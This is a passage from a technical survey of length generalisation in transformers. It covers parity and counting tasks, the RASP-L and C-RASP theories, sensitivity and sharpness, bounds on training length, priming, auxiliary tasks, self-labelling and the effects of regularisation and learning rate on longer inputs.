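| Final only | He and colleagues | One length per model, 8 to 256 bits | 66% at 8 bits, chance above that |
| Final only | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 2 bits up to 20 or 30 | Not learned |
| Final only | Delétang and colleagues | 1 to 40 bits, new strings throughout | Near-optimal |
| Final only | Anil and colleagues | 30 bits with 10 to 20 ones, pretrained models | 100% |

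Li and Lu scored every position in the string, which makes the failure on longer inputs look less severe than it was. Their transformer got 97.6 per cent of positions right at 16 bits, 72.7 per cent at 32 and 60.6 per cent at 64. A model that kept its accuracy on the first 16 positions and guessed the rest would score 74 per cent at 32 bits and 62 per cent at 64. The transformer did slightly worse than that, so it had learned almost nothing that worked past position 16. A simple recurrent network trained on the same labels was perfect at all three lengths.

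Transformers that do learn from final answers seem to learn the counting shortcut. *ALTA* (2024), which describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, compares trained models with a program that counts the ones and then takes the remainder. The trained models behaved much like that program. With relative position encodings, they got some longer strings right, but only because those strings had no more than 20 ones, the most in the training data. They did not generalise at all to strings with more ones.

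Label density also matters on tasks other than parity. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), small transformers read a list of connections in a network and had to say whether a particular connection was in it. They could not learn this from the final answer alone. They learned it at almost every size when a label after each connection said whether it was the right one, and one configuration also handled lists longer than those in training. The researchers also moved the question to the front of the list, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

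Giving a model the correct running result at every step of training cannot make up for too few layers. In a study by He and colleagues, models received this training on a task closely related to S5 that uses only the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Models with 2 layers could follow about the first 8 rearrangements, models with 4 layers about 30, and models with 8 layers about 110. Beyond those points, their accuracy fell.

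## Predicting from the task whether the general rule will be learned

Before training a model, one can work out how many layers a task needs, but this does not explain every failure. One layer would be enough to compute parity at any length, yet transformers trained on short sequences still fail on longer ones. Three theories from 2023 and 2024 offer further checks. Two concern whether a transformer can express the general rule simply, and the third whether training is likely to find it.

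### Writing the rule as a short program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed the RASP-L conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They are a different team from the one that trained models on 40-digit sums. The conjecture builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Some operations change each position separately, as the small network in a layer does, and others gather information from earlier positions, as attention does. A program has no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer.

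RASP includes operations that a transformer could represent but would be unlikely to learn. Zhou and colleagues removed these to make RASP-L, or learnable RASP. Ordinary values in RASP-L are small whole numbers. Position numbers and counts can grow without limit, but a program may only compare them or raise or lower them by one. For example, it can't halve a position number to find the middle of the input, because position encodings that support halving on 20 tokens may not support it on 50.

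The conjecture applies to transformers that are nearly perfect on their training distribution. Such a model is likely to generalise to longer inputs if one transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can express that solution, and no shorter program fits the training data but fails at other lengths. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their data, which would be a shortcut whenever one fits and is shorter than the general rule.

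Counting is a task with a short program. Given the prompt 2 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop, with one token for each number. The program first writes the start number from the prompt. After that, it compares the latest token with the end number, stops if they match, and otherwise writes the next number up. The same instructions work for a count of 4 numbers or 100. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. The start and end numbers in training came from the whole range, so longer counts contained no unfamiliar tokens. When all the training examples had the same length, the models did not generalise.

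Zhou and colleagues found no short RASP-L program for parity. Keeping a running bit requires a loop, which RASP-L does not have. A program could count the ones instead, but it couldn't divide the count by 2 to see whether it is odd. In their experiments, transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than those in training.

Changing the format can give parity a short program. In one format, each bit gets a letter, so 00110 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, and the model must write + c − d +, where + means an even number of ones so far and − means an odd number. At each step the model either finds the letter of the next 1 or flips the latest sign, and both operations are short at any length. Every model trained on up to 40 bits in this format was perfect at 50 bits. Having the model write the number of ones modulo 10 before its answer did not help with longer strings, since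 it still had to find the total in a single pass.

The conjecture matched the results on all seven tasks. Models generalised on the four with short programs, which were counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying lists that have no repeats. They failed on parity, addition in the usual format and copying strings of only two symbols. Earlier studies had reported how transformers perform on several of these tasks, so this was not a blind test.

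Another experiment tested the preference for short programs more directly. The task was to determine whether 20 bits were all ones. In training, the last five bits were always ones, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted the data perfectly. The trained transformer still got every answer right when the only zero was among those five bits. This fits the conjecture, because "look for a zero anywhere" is a one-line program, and leaving out five positions would make it longer.

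The conjecture is hard to apply strictly. No practical method is known for finding the shortest program for a task, so failing to find a short one is weak evidence that none exists. The language is also not fully defined. Its rules forbid comparing two counts, but Zhou and colleagues' program for deciding whether ones outnumber zeros does this. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the link between short programs and learning. A large network with random starting weights mixes many computations, and training can strengthen the right one only after that computation has begun to improve the answers.

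### Programs that count

C-RASP, a related language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has precise rules, so researchers can prove that a task has no program in it. At each position *i*, a program holds true-or-false values and whole-number counts. Its basic operation is

*C*(*i*) = #[*j* ≤ *i* : *B*(*j*)]

which gives the number of positions up to *i* where the condition *B* is true. The program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Its answer is the final condition at the last position.

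Majority, the task of saying whether a string has more ones than zeros, needs two counts and a comparison. On 01101, the count of ones goes 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and the count of zeros goes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. The final counts are 3 and 2, so the answer is yes. A transformer can make the same comparison by spreading its attention evenly over the string. This gives it the fractions of ones and zeros instead of the counts, but both fractions have the same denominator, so the result is the same. Parity depends on whether the exact count of ones is odd, which can't be determined by comparing that count with another.

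A program can also count the positions where an earlier comparison had a given result. To check whether brackets of one type match, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks the position if there are more closing than opening brackets. The brackets match if no position is marked and the two totals are equal at the end.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends C-RASP so that programs can use position labels that repeat at a fixed interval, such as odd and even, and can refer to tokens a fixed distance back. It proves that even with these additions, no program computes parity. No program solves a simple version of the flip-flop task either, which fits the scattered errors that transformers make on it. A separate proof rules out copying arbitrary strings and adding *n*-digit numbers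 for the wider class of transformers that the theory covers.

The team then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They chose the training settings by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so the test lengths did not influence the choice. Of 17 finite-state tasks from an earlier benchmark, 13 have a program in the extended language, and the team proved that the other four do not. Models with position encodings generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. This strongly supports using the existence of a program to predict generalisation, although the test inputs were at most three times the maximum training length.

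Finding a C-RASP program for a task, or proving that none exists, can take considerable skill. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether a given finite-state task has one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects an input string can have on the state, which is 120 for S5.

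They also show that intuition can easily be wrong. Length generalisation differed sharply between recognising strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and recognising strings built from ab and aabb. A counting program can solve the first task. When the b's are one ahead, the string is either entering or leaving a bbaa block, and the two cases need different next letters. Each complete bbaa block reaches that point once after a b and once after an a, so a program can tell the cases apart by comparing how often each has happened. In the second task, the corresponding point is where the a's are one ahead. An ab block reaches it only after an a, while an aabb block reaches it once after each letter, so the same comparison doesn't work.

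### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues also proved that an idealised learner will generalise on any task with a program in the extended form of C-RASP. For each input limit *n*, the learner is given the right answer to every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. It chooses a transformer that gives all those answers and has a complexity penalty within 1/*n* of the lowest possible for such a transformer. The penalty grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions that is caused only by their position encodings. Position encodings can affect the computation only through the distance between tokens, so the computation is the same wherever the input starts.

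According to the theorem, once *n* exceeds some length *N*₀, the chosen transformer is right on every input of up to *n* tokens, including inputs up to twice as long as any the learner has seen. The proof relies on the penalty staying bounded, which limits the chosen transformers to a finite number of different procedures. Each wrong procedure fails at some length, and the learner rejects it once the known answers include that failure, so eventually only correct procedures remain.

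Unlike this setup, real training uses a sample of inputs instead of all of them, and adjusts weights step by step with no guarantee of finding the simplest solution. Standard training also omits the penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual starting weights have a similar effect on the attention term. The theorem covers only models with absolute position encodings or none, and it does not give a value for *N*₀, which researchers have tried to estimate in separate work on bounds. It also does not prove that a model must fail at twice the training length on a task without a program.

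The set of possible tokens is also fixed. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP with a similar guarantee for growing vocabularies. It also notes that C-RASP has been highly predictive in experiments, despite the idealised learner.

### Why a sensitive task is hard to learn

A rule can have a simple solution that training rarely finds. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) relates this to the rule's average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped.

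For strings of three bits, parity has a sensitivity of 3, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, but in each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two matching bits does. The average over all eight strings is therefore 6 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.5. For *n* bits, parity has a sensitivity of *n*, while that of majority grows with √*n*, since a single flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. At 101 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 101 and majority about 8. A task whose answer is just the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every length.

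In a long string, one bit has little effect on an evenly weighted average, so a transformer must amplify that effect if every bit is to matter. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences when the values vary little. But amplification also magnifies small errors in the weights, and parity requires more amplification as the input gets longer.

Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, the average squared change in a model's output after a small random change to its weights. If the two answers are coded as 1 and −1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length *n*, minus a term that becomes tiny in wide networks. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1 however small the change to the weights, which is about the squared error of a model that outputs 0 for every string. For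 majority, the bound falls to zero as inputs get longer, because average sensitivity grows only in proportion to √*n*.

According to this argument, training has difficulty finding a good solution to parity because such a solution occupies a very small region of the possible weights. Even if training comes close to a solution that works at every length, any remaining error in the weights will eventually make the answers wrong as inputs get longer.

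The experiments agree with the theory at short lengths. The researchers trained transformers on four tasks with 4 to 30 bits, using ten sets of starting weights for each length, and discarded runs that did not learn the task. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was far lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the models solved the task.

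Another experiment suggests that when the training data fit more than one rule, transformers tend towards a less sensitive one, in which fewer bits of the input matter. The researchers assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits and trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The models' answers to all the strings formed a less sensitive rule than the assigned answers did.

Writing out the running parity avoids the problem, because each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit. With this scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

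The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs and does not describe how training proceeds. It also covers only models that give a single answer and let every position attend to every other, whereas most language models can attend only to earlier tokens. Low sensitivity also does not guarantee that a model will learn the general rule. In the flip-flop task, few tokens affect the answer, but no C-RASP program solves it.

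### How well the predictions hold

In October 2026, Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson compared seven theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out whether each theory classes a task as easy or hard, then checked these classifications against how small transformers performed. For length generalisation, they trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They trained every combination of three model sizes and nine position encodings with five seeds, giving 135 runs per task. A task counted as a success if at least one run had a chance-corrected score of 90 per cent or more at every test size. For tasks with a long answer, the score was exact-match accuracy without the correction.

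By this standard, six tasks succeeded and ten failed. The table counts the correct predictions for each theory.

| Theory | Tasks it classes as easy | Correct predictions of success | Correct predictions of failure | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Those with a counting program | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | Finite-state tasks that need no remainders | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
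| AC0 | Those that fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | The same, with gates that can also count | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | Those that machines with small memories can solve in a fixed number of message rounds | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Those in which later tokens need a fixed amount of information from earlier ones | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
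| Sensitivity | Yes-or-no tasks with sensitivity that grows more slowly than length | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

C-RASP did best, with 13 of 16 predictions correct, but no theory explained the whole pattern. Predicting failure every time would have scored 10, and among the theories that covered every task, only C-RASP clearly beat that. One of its correct predictions, for matching brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, depends on a single successful run out of 135.

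Across the seven theories, 27 of 34 predictions of failure were right, compared with 33 of 68 predictions of success. This is partly because models failed on most of the tasks. Predictions of success are also less reliable because a proof that a solution exists does not show that training will find it.

The successes reflect the best of 135 runs, not a typical one. The failures come from models trained on only 8,192 examples, so more data or longer training might change some of them.

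### A checklist before training

1. Write down a procedure that works at every length. If it needs a loop, a remainder or arithmetic on position numbers, expect a transformer to fail when it must answer in a single pass.
2. Look for a C-RASP program. For a finite-state task, the procedure by Yang and colleagues can settle whether one exists.
3. Estimate how many input tokens would change the answer if altered. If the number grows in proportion to length, expect trouble even at the training lengths.
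4. Look for a simpler procedure that fits all the training data but fails on longer inputs. If there is one, change the data.
5. If the task fails one of the first three checks, consider a format in which the model writes intermediate results, and repeat the checks for each token it must write.

These checks can be wrong in both directions. C-RASP has programs for matching brackets nested at most four levels deep. The small transformers in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* learned this task at every length they trained on, with one type of bracket and with two. But in the length test, no run succeeded up to size 256 on either version.

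The opposite error occurred on a lookup task, in which the model had to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and report the symbol that came after it. No C-RASP program can do this, yet five of the 27 configurations succeeded. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that C-RASP leaves out an important ability of attention, selecting tokens by their content. They also prove that some lookup tasks need only a single attention head but require an exponentially larger C-RASP program.

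But the test may have been too easy. The inputs were random strings of four symbols with no symbol twice in a row, so the last symbol usually also appears a few places earlier. The chance that it does not appear in the previous 31 places is (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000. The longer strings therefore almost never required the model to look further back than it had in training. Strings in which the last symbol's previous appearance is far back would better test whether the models learned the general rule.

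A model can also fail as predicted but for a different reason. Parity has no C-RASP program, but Altabaa and colleagues found that models trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity got only 50 to 59 per cent of their training examples right. These models failed even at the length they were trained on, which fits the sensitivity argument better. Checking accuracy on the training data first can therefore help avoid wrongly blaming a failure on input length.

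Some rules can be written as a program, but only a long one. Addition with the highest digit written first is an example, because carries can chain across many digits. Zhou and colleagues trained models on this task with labels that marked each digit's place. The models generalised to longer random sums but failed when a carry had to travel further than in training. When short and long carries appeared equally often in the training data, the models also handled long carries in longer sums.

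## Choosing the training lengths and the training schedule

A shortcut such as the lookup table for parity survives training as long as no training example contradicts it. Longer strings can contradict it, and for some kinds of rule one can calculate how long they have to be.

### How long the examples must be

For finite automata, there is an exact length bound. If two automata with *m* and *n* states give the same yes-or-no answer on every string of up to *m* + *n* − 2 symbols, they agree on all longer strings too.

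To see why, pool all *m* + *n* states, and put two states in the same group if no string of up to *k* further symbols leads them to different answers. At *k* = 0 there are two groups, the yes states and the no states. (If there is only one group, the automata agree trivially.) Each increase in *k* either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later increase does. There can be at most *m* + *n* groups, so the splitting ends by *k* = *m* + *n* − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the automata give the same answer on every string.

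For two automata with two states each, the limit is 2. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* illustrates this case with an automaton that computes parity. Strings of length 0 and 1 show that it starts in the even state, stays there on a 0 and moves to the odd state on a 1, but they don't show what it does from the odd state. An automaton that outputs "odd" forever after the first 1 also fits these strings, but the string 11 rules it out.

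The lookup table is also an automaton. If it lists the counts from 0 to 20 and treats every higher count as 20, it has 21 states. A string of at most 21 + 2 − 2 = 21 symbols is then enough to tell it apart from the two-state rule, and the two first differ at exactly that length, on a string of 21 ones.

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that always picks the simplest automaton that fits its data. If the true rule has *c* states, the learner never picks an automaton with more than *c* states, so training on all strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols is enough for it to learn the rule. Parity needs two states, so seven strings are enough. Checking whether five objects are back in their original places needs 120 states, so the same guarantee requires every sequence of up to 238 rearrangements. Even with only two rearrangements to choose from, there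 are almost 10⁷² such sequences.

### Bounds for transformers

The same reasoning works for other families of rules. The necessary training length is the shortest one at which any two different rules of the allowed complexity differ on at least one string. At shorter lengths, some pair of rules fits the same data, so a learner could pick the wrong one. The necessary length is finite if there are finitely many rules of that complexity, but it may be impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can always decide whether two descriptions define the same rule.

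They then derive bounds for simple programs in C-RASP, the counting language that predicts fairly well which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs. Their one-layer programs test whether

*a* × (number of ones) > *b* × (length) + *d*

where *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers no larger than *T*. Majority is the case *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *d* = 0. The fractions *b*/*a* in two such programs, if they differ, differ by at least 1/*T*². In a string with several times *T*² bits, the two thresholds are therefore far enough apart for some number of ones to fall between them, and the programs disagree there.

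| Family of rules | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, *c* | 2*c* − 2 |
| C-RASP, simple one-layer programs | Largest number in the program, *T* | Of order *T*² |
| C-RASP, a restricted form with two layers | *T*, and the number of first-layer heads, *K* | *T* raised to a power of order *K* |
| C-RASP, two or more layers | Program size | Finite, but with no computable bound |
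| Transformers with fixed precision | Size of the equivalent program | Exponential in the size |

The last two rows come from *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. The negative result uses the fact that, for any equation in whole numbers, there is a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of certain symbols in it solve the equation. For example, the smallest solution of *x*⁴ + *y*⁴ + *z*⁴ = *w*⁴ in positive whole numbers is 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481. A program that checks for positive solutions therefore gives the same answers as one that rejects everything on all strings shorter than about 1.15 million symbols.

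No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution. A computable bound on the training length would give such an algorithm, since a computer could run the program on every string up to that length and check whether it accepts any. The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers if their precision can grow with input length. This is a worst-case result, and the necessary length for a particular task may still be short.

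With fixed precision, a length bound exists but is exponential in the size of the program, and the paper proves that some programs need strings that long. Fixed-precision models can't compare two counts that grow without limit, so this result doesn't cover majority.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, relate the training length to properties of the transformer itself. They consider two idealised transformers with one attention layer that agree to within ε on every input of up to *N* tokens. The outputs then stay within a constant multiple of ε on all longer inputs, provided that *N* is of the order of the larger of

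2^(*p*/γ) and *L*²Δ⁷*S*⁶τ²/ε²

Here *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the interval at which position labels repeat, *S* is the number of possible tokens, and τ is how many tokens back the model can use exact distances. The first term depends on the precision in bits, *p*, and on the smallest gap between attention scores, γ. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, it is about 4 billion tokens. This term guarantees that attention ignores everything but the highest scores, but Izzo and colleagues note that this behaviour can begin at much shorter lengths. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which tasks need longer training inputs than for calculating how long those inputs should be.

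The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same mix of tokens at the positions that receive attention. Each model gives nearly the same output on both inputs. Since the two models agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one.

Izzo and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks that have this property, such as computing a function of the relative numbers of 0s and 1s, or averaging the bits at every *p*-th position. Errors levelled off as the test inputs got longer. The plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer, and higher when the function varied more rapidly or *p* was larger. Parity has no such short substitute, because two strings with almost the same proportion of 1s can have opposite answers.

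A second theorem covers average error on random inputs, and it applies only when the short and long inputs resemble each other. If short inputs use one set of tokens and long inputs use another, no training length is enough, because the change in tokens could happen at any length.

### A few long strings or many short ones

The bounds for automata and C-RASP assume that the learner has every string up to the length limit. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues analyzed the case where it has only a random sample, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Such a model behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Such an automaton can check, for example, whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared yet.

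In the theory, exposing a difference between the learned rule and the true one takes at most *C* changes of state, where *C* is a threshold length. With strings shorter than *C*, there is no guarantee, however many the learner has. Few random strings of length exactly *C* may be informative, because with *s* equally likely symbols, the chance that every symbol causes the next change can be as low as *s*⁻ᶜ. At least half of random strings of length *sC* get through all the changes.

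Suppose there are two symbols and *C* is 10. The guarantee then requires 1,024 times as many examples with strings of length 10 as it would if every string were informative, but only about 1.7 times as many with strings of length 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the total number of training tokens required by a factor of about 300.

The 15-letter version of the alphabet task shows the same effect. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters contains all 15, so a model that always answers "no" would fit almost any sample of them. Among strings of 50 letters, about 60 per cent contain all 15.

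Henry and colleagues trained transformers on this task and two others, with ten seeds, and tested them at five times the training length. As predicted, longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of examples the models needed. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model mattered little. The team kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would achieve a perfect fit. The formulas give growth rates rather than usable training lengths, because their constants are enormous at normal precision. They also don't cover parity, which keeps returning to the same two states.

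When choosing a training length, it helps to work out how often sequences of that length contain the event that distinguishes the shortcut from the correct rule. Longer sequences are much more likely to contain every symbol in an alphabet, but extra length helps much less with addition. Long carries remain rare even in 100-digit sums, so it is better to include them in the training data deliberately.

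### Why a perfect fit is not a guarantee

A learner that picks the smallest automaton that fits its examples needs seven strings to learn parity, yet transformers trained on strings of up to 40 bits fail on slightly longer ones. One reason is that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, does not search for the smallest automaton. An automaton that keeps a running bit is far smaller than one that stores the lookup table, but the table is easier to implement in a transformer.

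Exact search isn't a practical alternative because, as Chen and colleagues point out, finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is computationally intractable in general. They say they chose an ideal learner to avoid the complications of real training.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* argues that because its assumptions are the best possible case, learning should be even harder for gradient descent on limited data. This argument holds for guarantees that must cover every rule in a family, but on a particular task, gradient descent may favour the right rule and find it from shorter examples than the worst case requires. A positive bound is weak evidence about a model trained by gradient descent unless there is separate evidence that training leads to simple rules.

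### Adding a few long examples

If some long examples are available, the simplest approach is to mix them into the training set. Jelassi and colleagues, who call this priming, used it for multiplication after changes to the position encoding had failed. They trained their models on 5,000 examples in which the first number had up to 5 digits and the second up to 3. When they replaced 50 of these with examples whose first number had 35 digits, the models could multiply other 35-digit numbers by 3-digit ones.

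The model needed more training on long examples than the figure of 50 suggests. Training went through the set 15,000 times, so the model processed long examples about 750,000 times. The team also generally counted examples by their first number and drew a new second number each time, so each long number may have appeared with many different multipliers.

Training a model on short products first and then fine-tuning it on long ones required many more long examples than priming did, and the model lost the ability to multiply short numbers. The number of priming examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the training set's size.

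A primed model has already trained on examples of the length used to test it, so a test at 35 digits has a length factor of 1 and does not measure length generalisation in the strict sense. Jelassi and colleagues used 500 priming examples to cover every length from 6 to 35 digits, or about 17 per length if spread evenly. They note that 500 examples alone would be far too few to learn such products, so the model must be reusing much of what it learned from short ones. Priming can therefore extend a model to a known maximum length with few additional examples, but it gives no assurance that the model will work on longer inputs.

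### Training on a related task that has long examples

Sometimes long examples exist only for a similar task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on a main task with short inputs and on one or more auxiliary tasks with longer inputs.

| Main task | Longest training input | Auxiliary task | Longest training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, lowest digit first | 16 digits | Addition without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
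| Addition, lowest digit first | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding what follows a given piece of the string | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its letter case | 16 characters | Each operation separately | 32 characters |
| Searching a maze, with backtracking | 32 places | Finding the shortest path | 64 places |

A model trained only on the main task failed on inputs longer than those in its training data. With the auxiliary tasks added, the best runs could also do the main task at about the lengths the auxiliary tasks covered. This roughly doubled the usable length, but accuracy on addition stayed low beyond the longest auxiliary inputs.

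In the first pairing, the auxiliary tasks contain almost the whole answer. For 57 + 68, writing the lowest digit first, adding without carries gives 5, 1, 0, and the incoming carries are 0, 1, 1. Adding these place by place gives 5, 2, 1, which is 125 written backwards. The model has practised both parts at 32 digits and only has to combine them. It did worse with only one auxiliary task, and addition without carries helped more than marking the carries. Transfer from subtraction is more impressive because the answers to subtraction problems are not parts of the sum.

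Auxiliary tasks also train the model on unfamiliar positions, but exposure to longer inputs alone did not explain the improvement. Cai and colleagues paired addition with a task that had the same layout but only required copying the first number, and paired copying a string with reversing it. Neither pairing helped. They found further evidence by switching off attention heads one at a time. At stages of training when the model handled longer inputs about as well on the main task as on the auxiliary task, it tended to rely on the same heads for both.

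The method is unreliable. Results varied widely across the five seeds for each pairing, even though all five used the same data. Accuracy on 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell sharply during a single run, while accuracy on up to 16 digits stayed high. Anyone using the method would need a few long examples of the main task to choose between runs.

The two training lengths also have to be close. Cai and colleagues varied both from 4 to 256 digits and compared accuracy on the two tasks across test lengths. Accuracy matched most closely when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. Accuracy also matches when both tasks fail at the same point, so the auxiliary task extends the main task only when its training length is between one and two times the main length. A model trained on 16-digit addition would probably not benefit much from 256-digit auxiliary examples.

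Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect. The researchers took copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its initial training and fine-tuned each one on addition and on mazes. Copies from later stages did better on longer inputs, even though the model could do neither task before fine-tuning.

### Letting the model label longer problems

When there are no long examples, the model can generate them. Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, start with a model that is reliable on short problems. They have it answer problems slightly longer than those it trained on, then use its answers as training data for the next round. This extended addition from 10 digits to 100 without changing the architecture or the position encoding.

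The method works only if the model is usually right just past its training length. Mistakes can build up because in each round the model learns from its answers in the previous one. Suppose each round adds one digit and introduces new errors in 1 per cent of the answers, and the model also learns all the earlier errors. After 90 rounds, only about 40 per cent of its answers would be right. Random errors do less damage because they have no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

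The researchers therefore filter the answers without knowing which ones are correct. One filter removes answers that are suspiciously short, since a model working beyond its training length often leaves out digits. Another trains several models with different seeds and keeps only the answers on which most of them agree. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all the models share, such as the errors on long carries that every Neural GPU made. Further rounds of training would reinforce these shared mistakes. Researchers could check for this with a set of long problems that have independently checked answers and include rare cases such as long carries.

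### Training time, regularisation and learning rate

Two models trained on the same examples can behave differently on longer inputs because of how training updates their weights. Most of the recent evidence for this comes from language models and linear recurrent models, so it may not apply to arithmetic.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* studies a 400-million-parameter transformer trained on 2,000-token pieces of text. With a standard recipe, which included weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every update), the model did best on longer texts fairly early in training. Without weight decay, it peaked later, at 44,000 steps, and its peak score on RULER, a set of tests of finding and using information in long texts, was 55 per cent higher. By the end of training, that score too had dropped to almost half its peak. The final checkpoint can therefore be a poor choice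 for long inputs.

Dropout, which sets a random share of a model's internal values to zero during training, slowed the decline, but only if it was applied in the right place. Dropout scales up the remaining values to keep the average the same. If every value is 1 and dropout zeroes half of them, the rest become 2 and the average is still 1. Transformers usually then normalise the values by dividing them by their root mean square. In this example, dropout has raised the root mean square from 1 to about 1.41, so the next layer receives an average of 0.71 in training but 1 in use, when dropout is off. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. The researchers also designed a version of dropout that keeps the spread of the values the same.

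They tested these options on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000-token texts, after limiting attention in most layers to the latest 4,000 tokens. The table shows RULER scores after brief further training, with dropout removing 30 per cent of values.

| Further training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
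| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| Dropout that also preserves the spread | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

The gains come with some loss of performance at the training length, and scores still fall as texts get longer. Dropout after normalisation gave perfect results up to 256,000 tokens on the easier task of finding one planted item in a long text.

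The spread-preserving dropout also helped Mamba2, a state-space model. On a string-copying task, Mamba2 reproduced 33 per cent of 150-token strings exactly when trained with weight decay, 43 per cent without weight decay, and 69 per cent with the spread-preserving dropout. Copying is the closest the study comes to an algorithmic task. It did not test addition, where Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that a dropout rate of 20 per cent badly harmed results on longer numbers. The newer study attributes that harm to the usual placement of dropout, but testing this explanation would require repeating the addition experiment with the corrected placement.

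The evidence is mixed on whether larger learning rates help models handle longer inputs. Anil and colleagues found that transformers trained on parity did better on longer strings with larger learning rates. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) found that larger learning rates made a single-layer linear recurrent model worse at predicting the next value of a noisy signal on longer sequences.

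In their experiment, the training sequences had 4, 8 or 16 steps, and the model's state was large enough to store any of them in full. The researchers proved that in this setting, all models that fit the training data perfectly make the same predictions up to the training length, but their predictions can differ without limit beyond it. At each step the model multiplies its state by the same matrix. A component that grows by 5 per cent a step has only about doubled after 16 steps, but after 1,000 it is about 10²¹ times its original size. Several such components can cancel each other out over the training steps and then stop cancelling on longer inputs.

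Kamber and Parhi trained each model until its error was as close to the minimum as the computer's precision allowed, then tested it on sequences of 10,000 steps. Models trained with small learning rates stayed close to the best possible predictor. Every model failed beyond its training length once the learning rate was high enough for training to reach the edge of stability, where any steeper error surface would make the updates overshoot. Among those models, higher rates generally led to faster-growing components.

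A transformer that counts ones has no direct counterpart to this runaway growth, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But they do rule out a general recommendation for large or small learning rates, so the learning rate, like other settings, has to be chosen using a validation set of longer inputs.

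## Writing out intermediate steps and formatting the input

Unlike longer examples or better training settings, a scratchpad changes the task itself. It turns one calculation over the whole input into a chain of short, identical steps. For parity, each step depends only on the previous value and one new bit.

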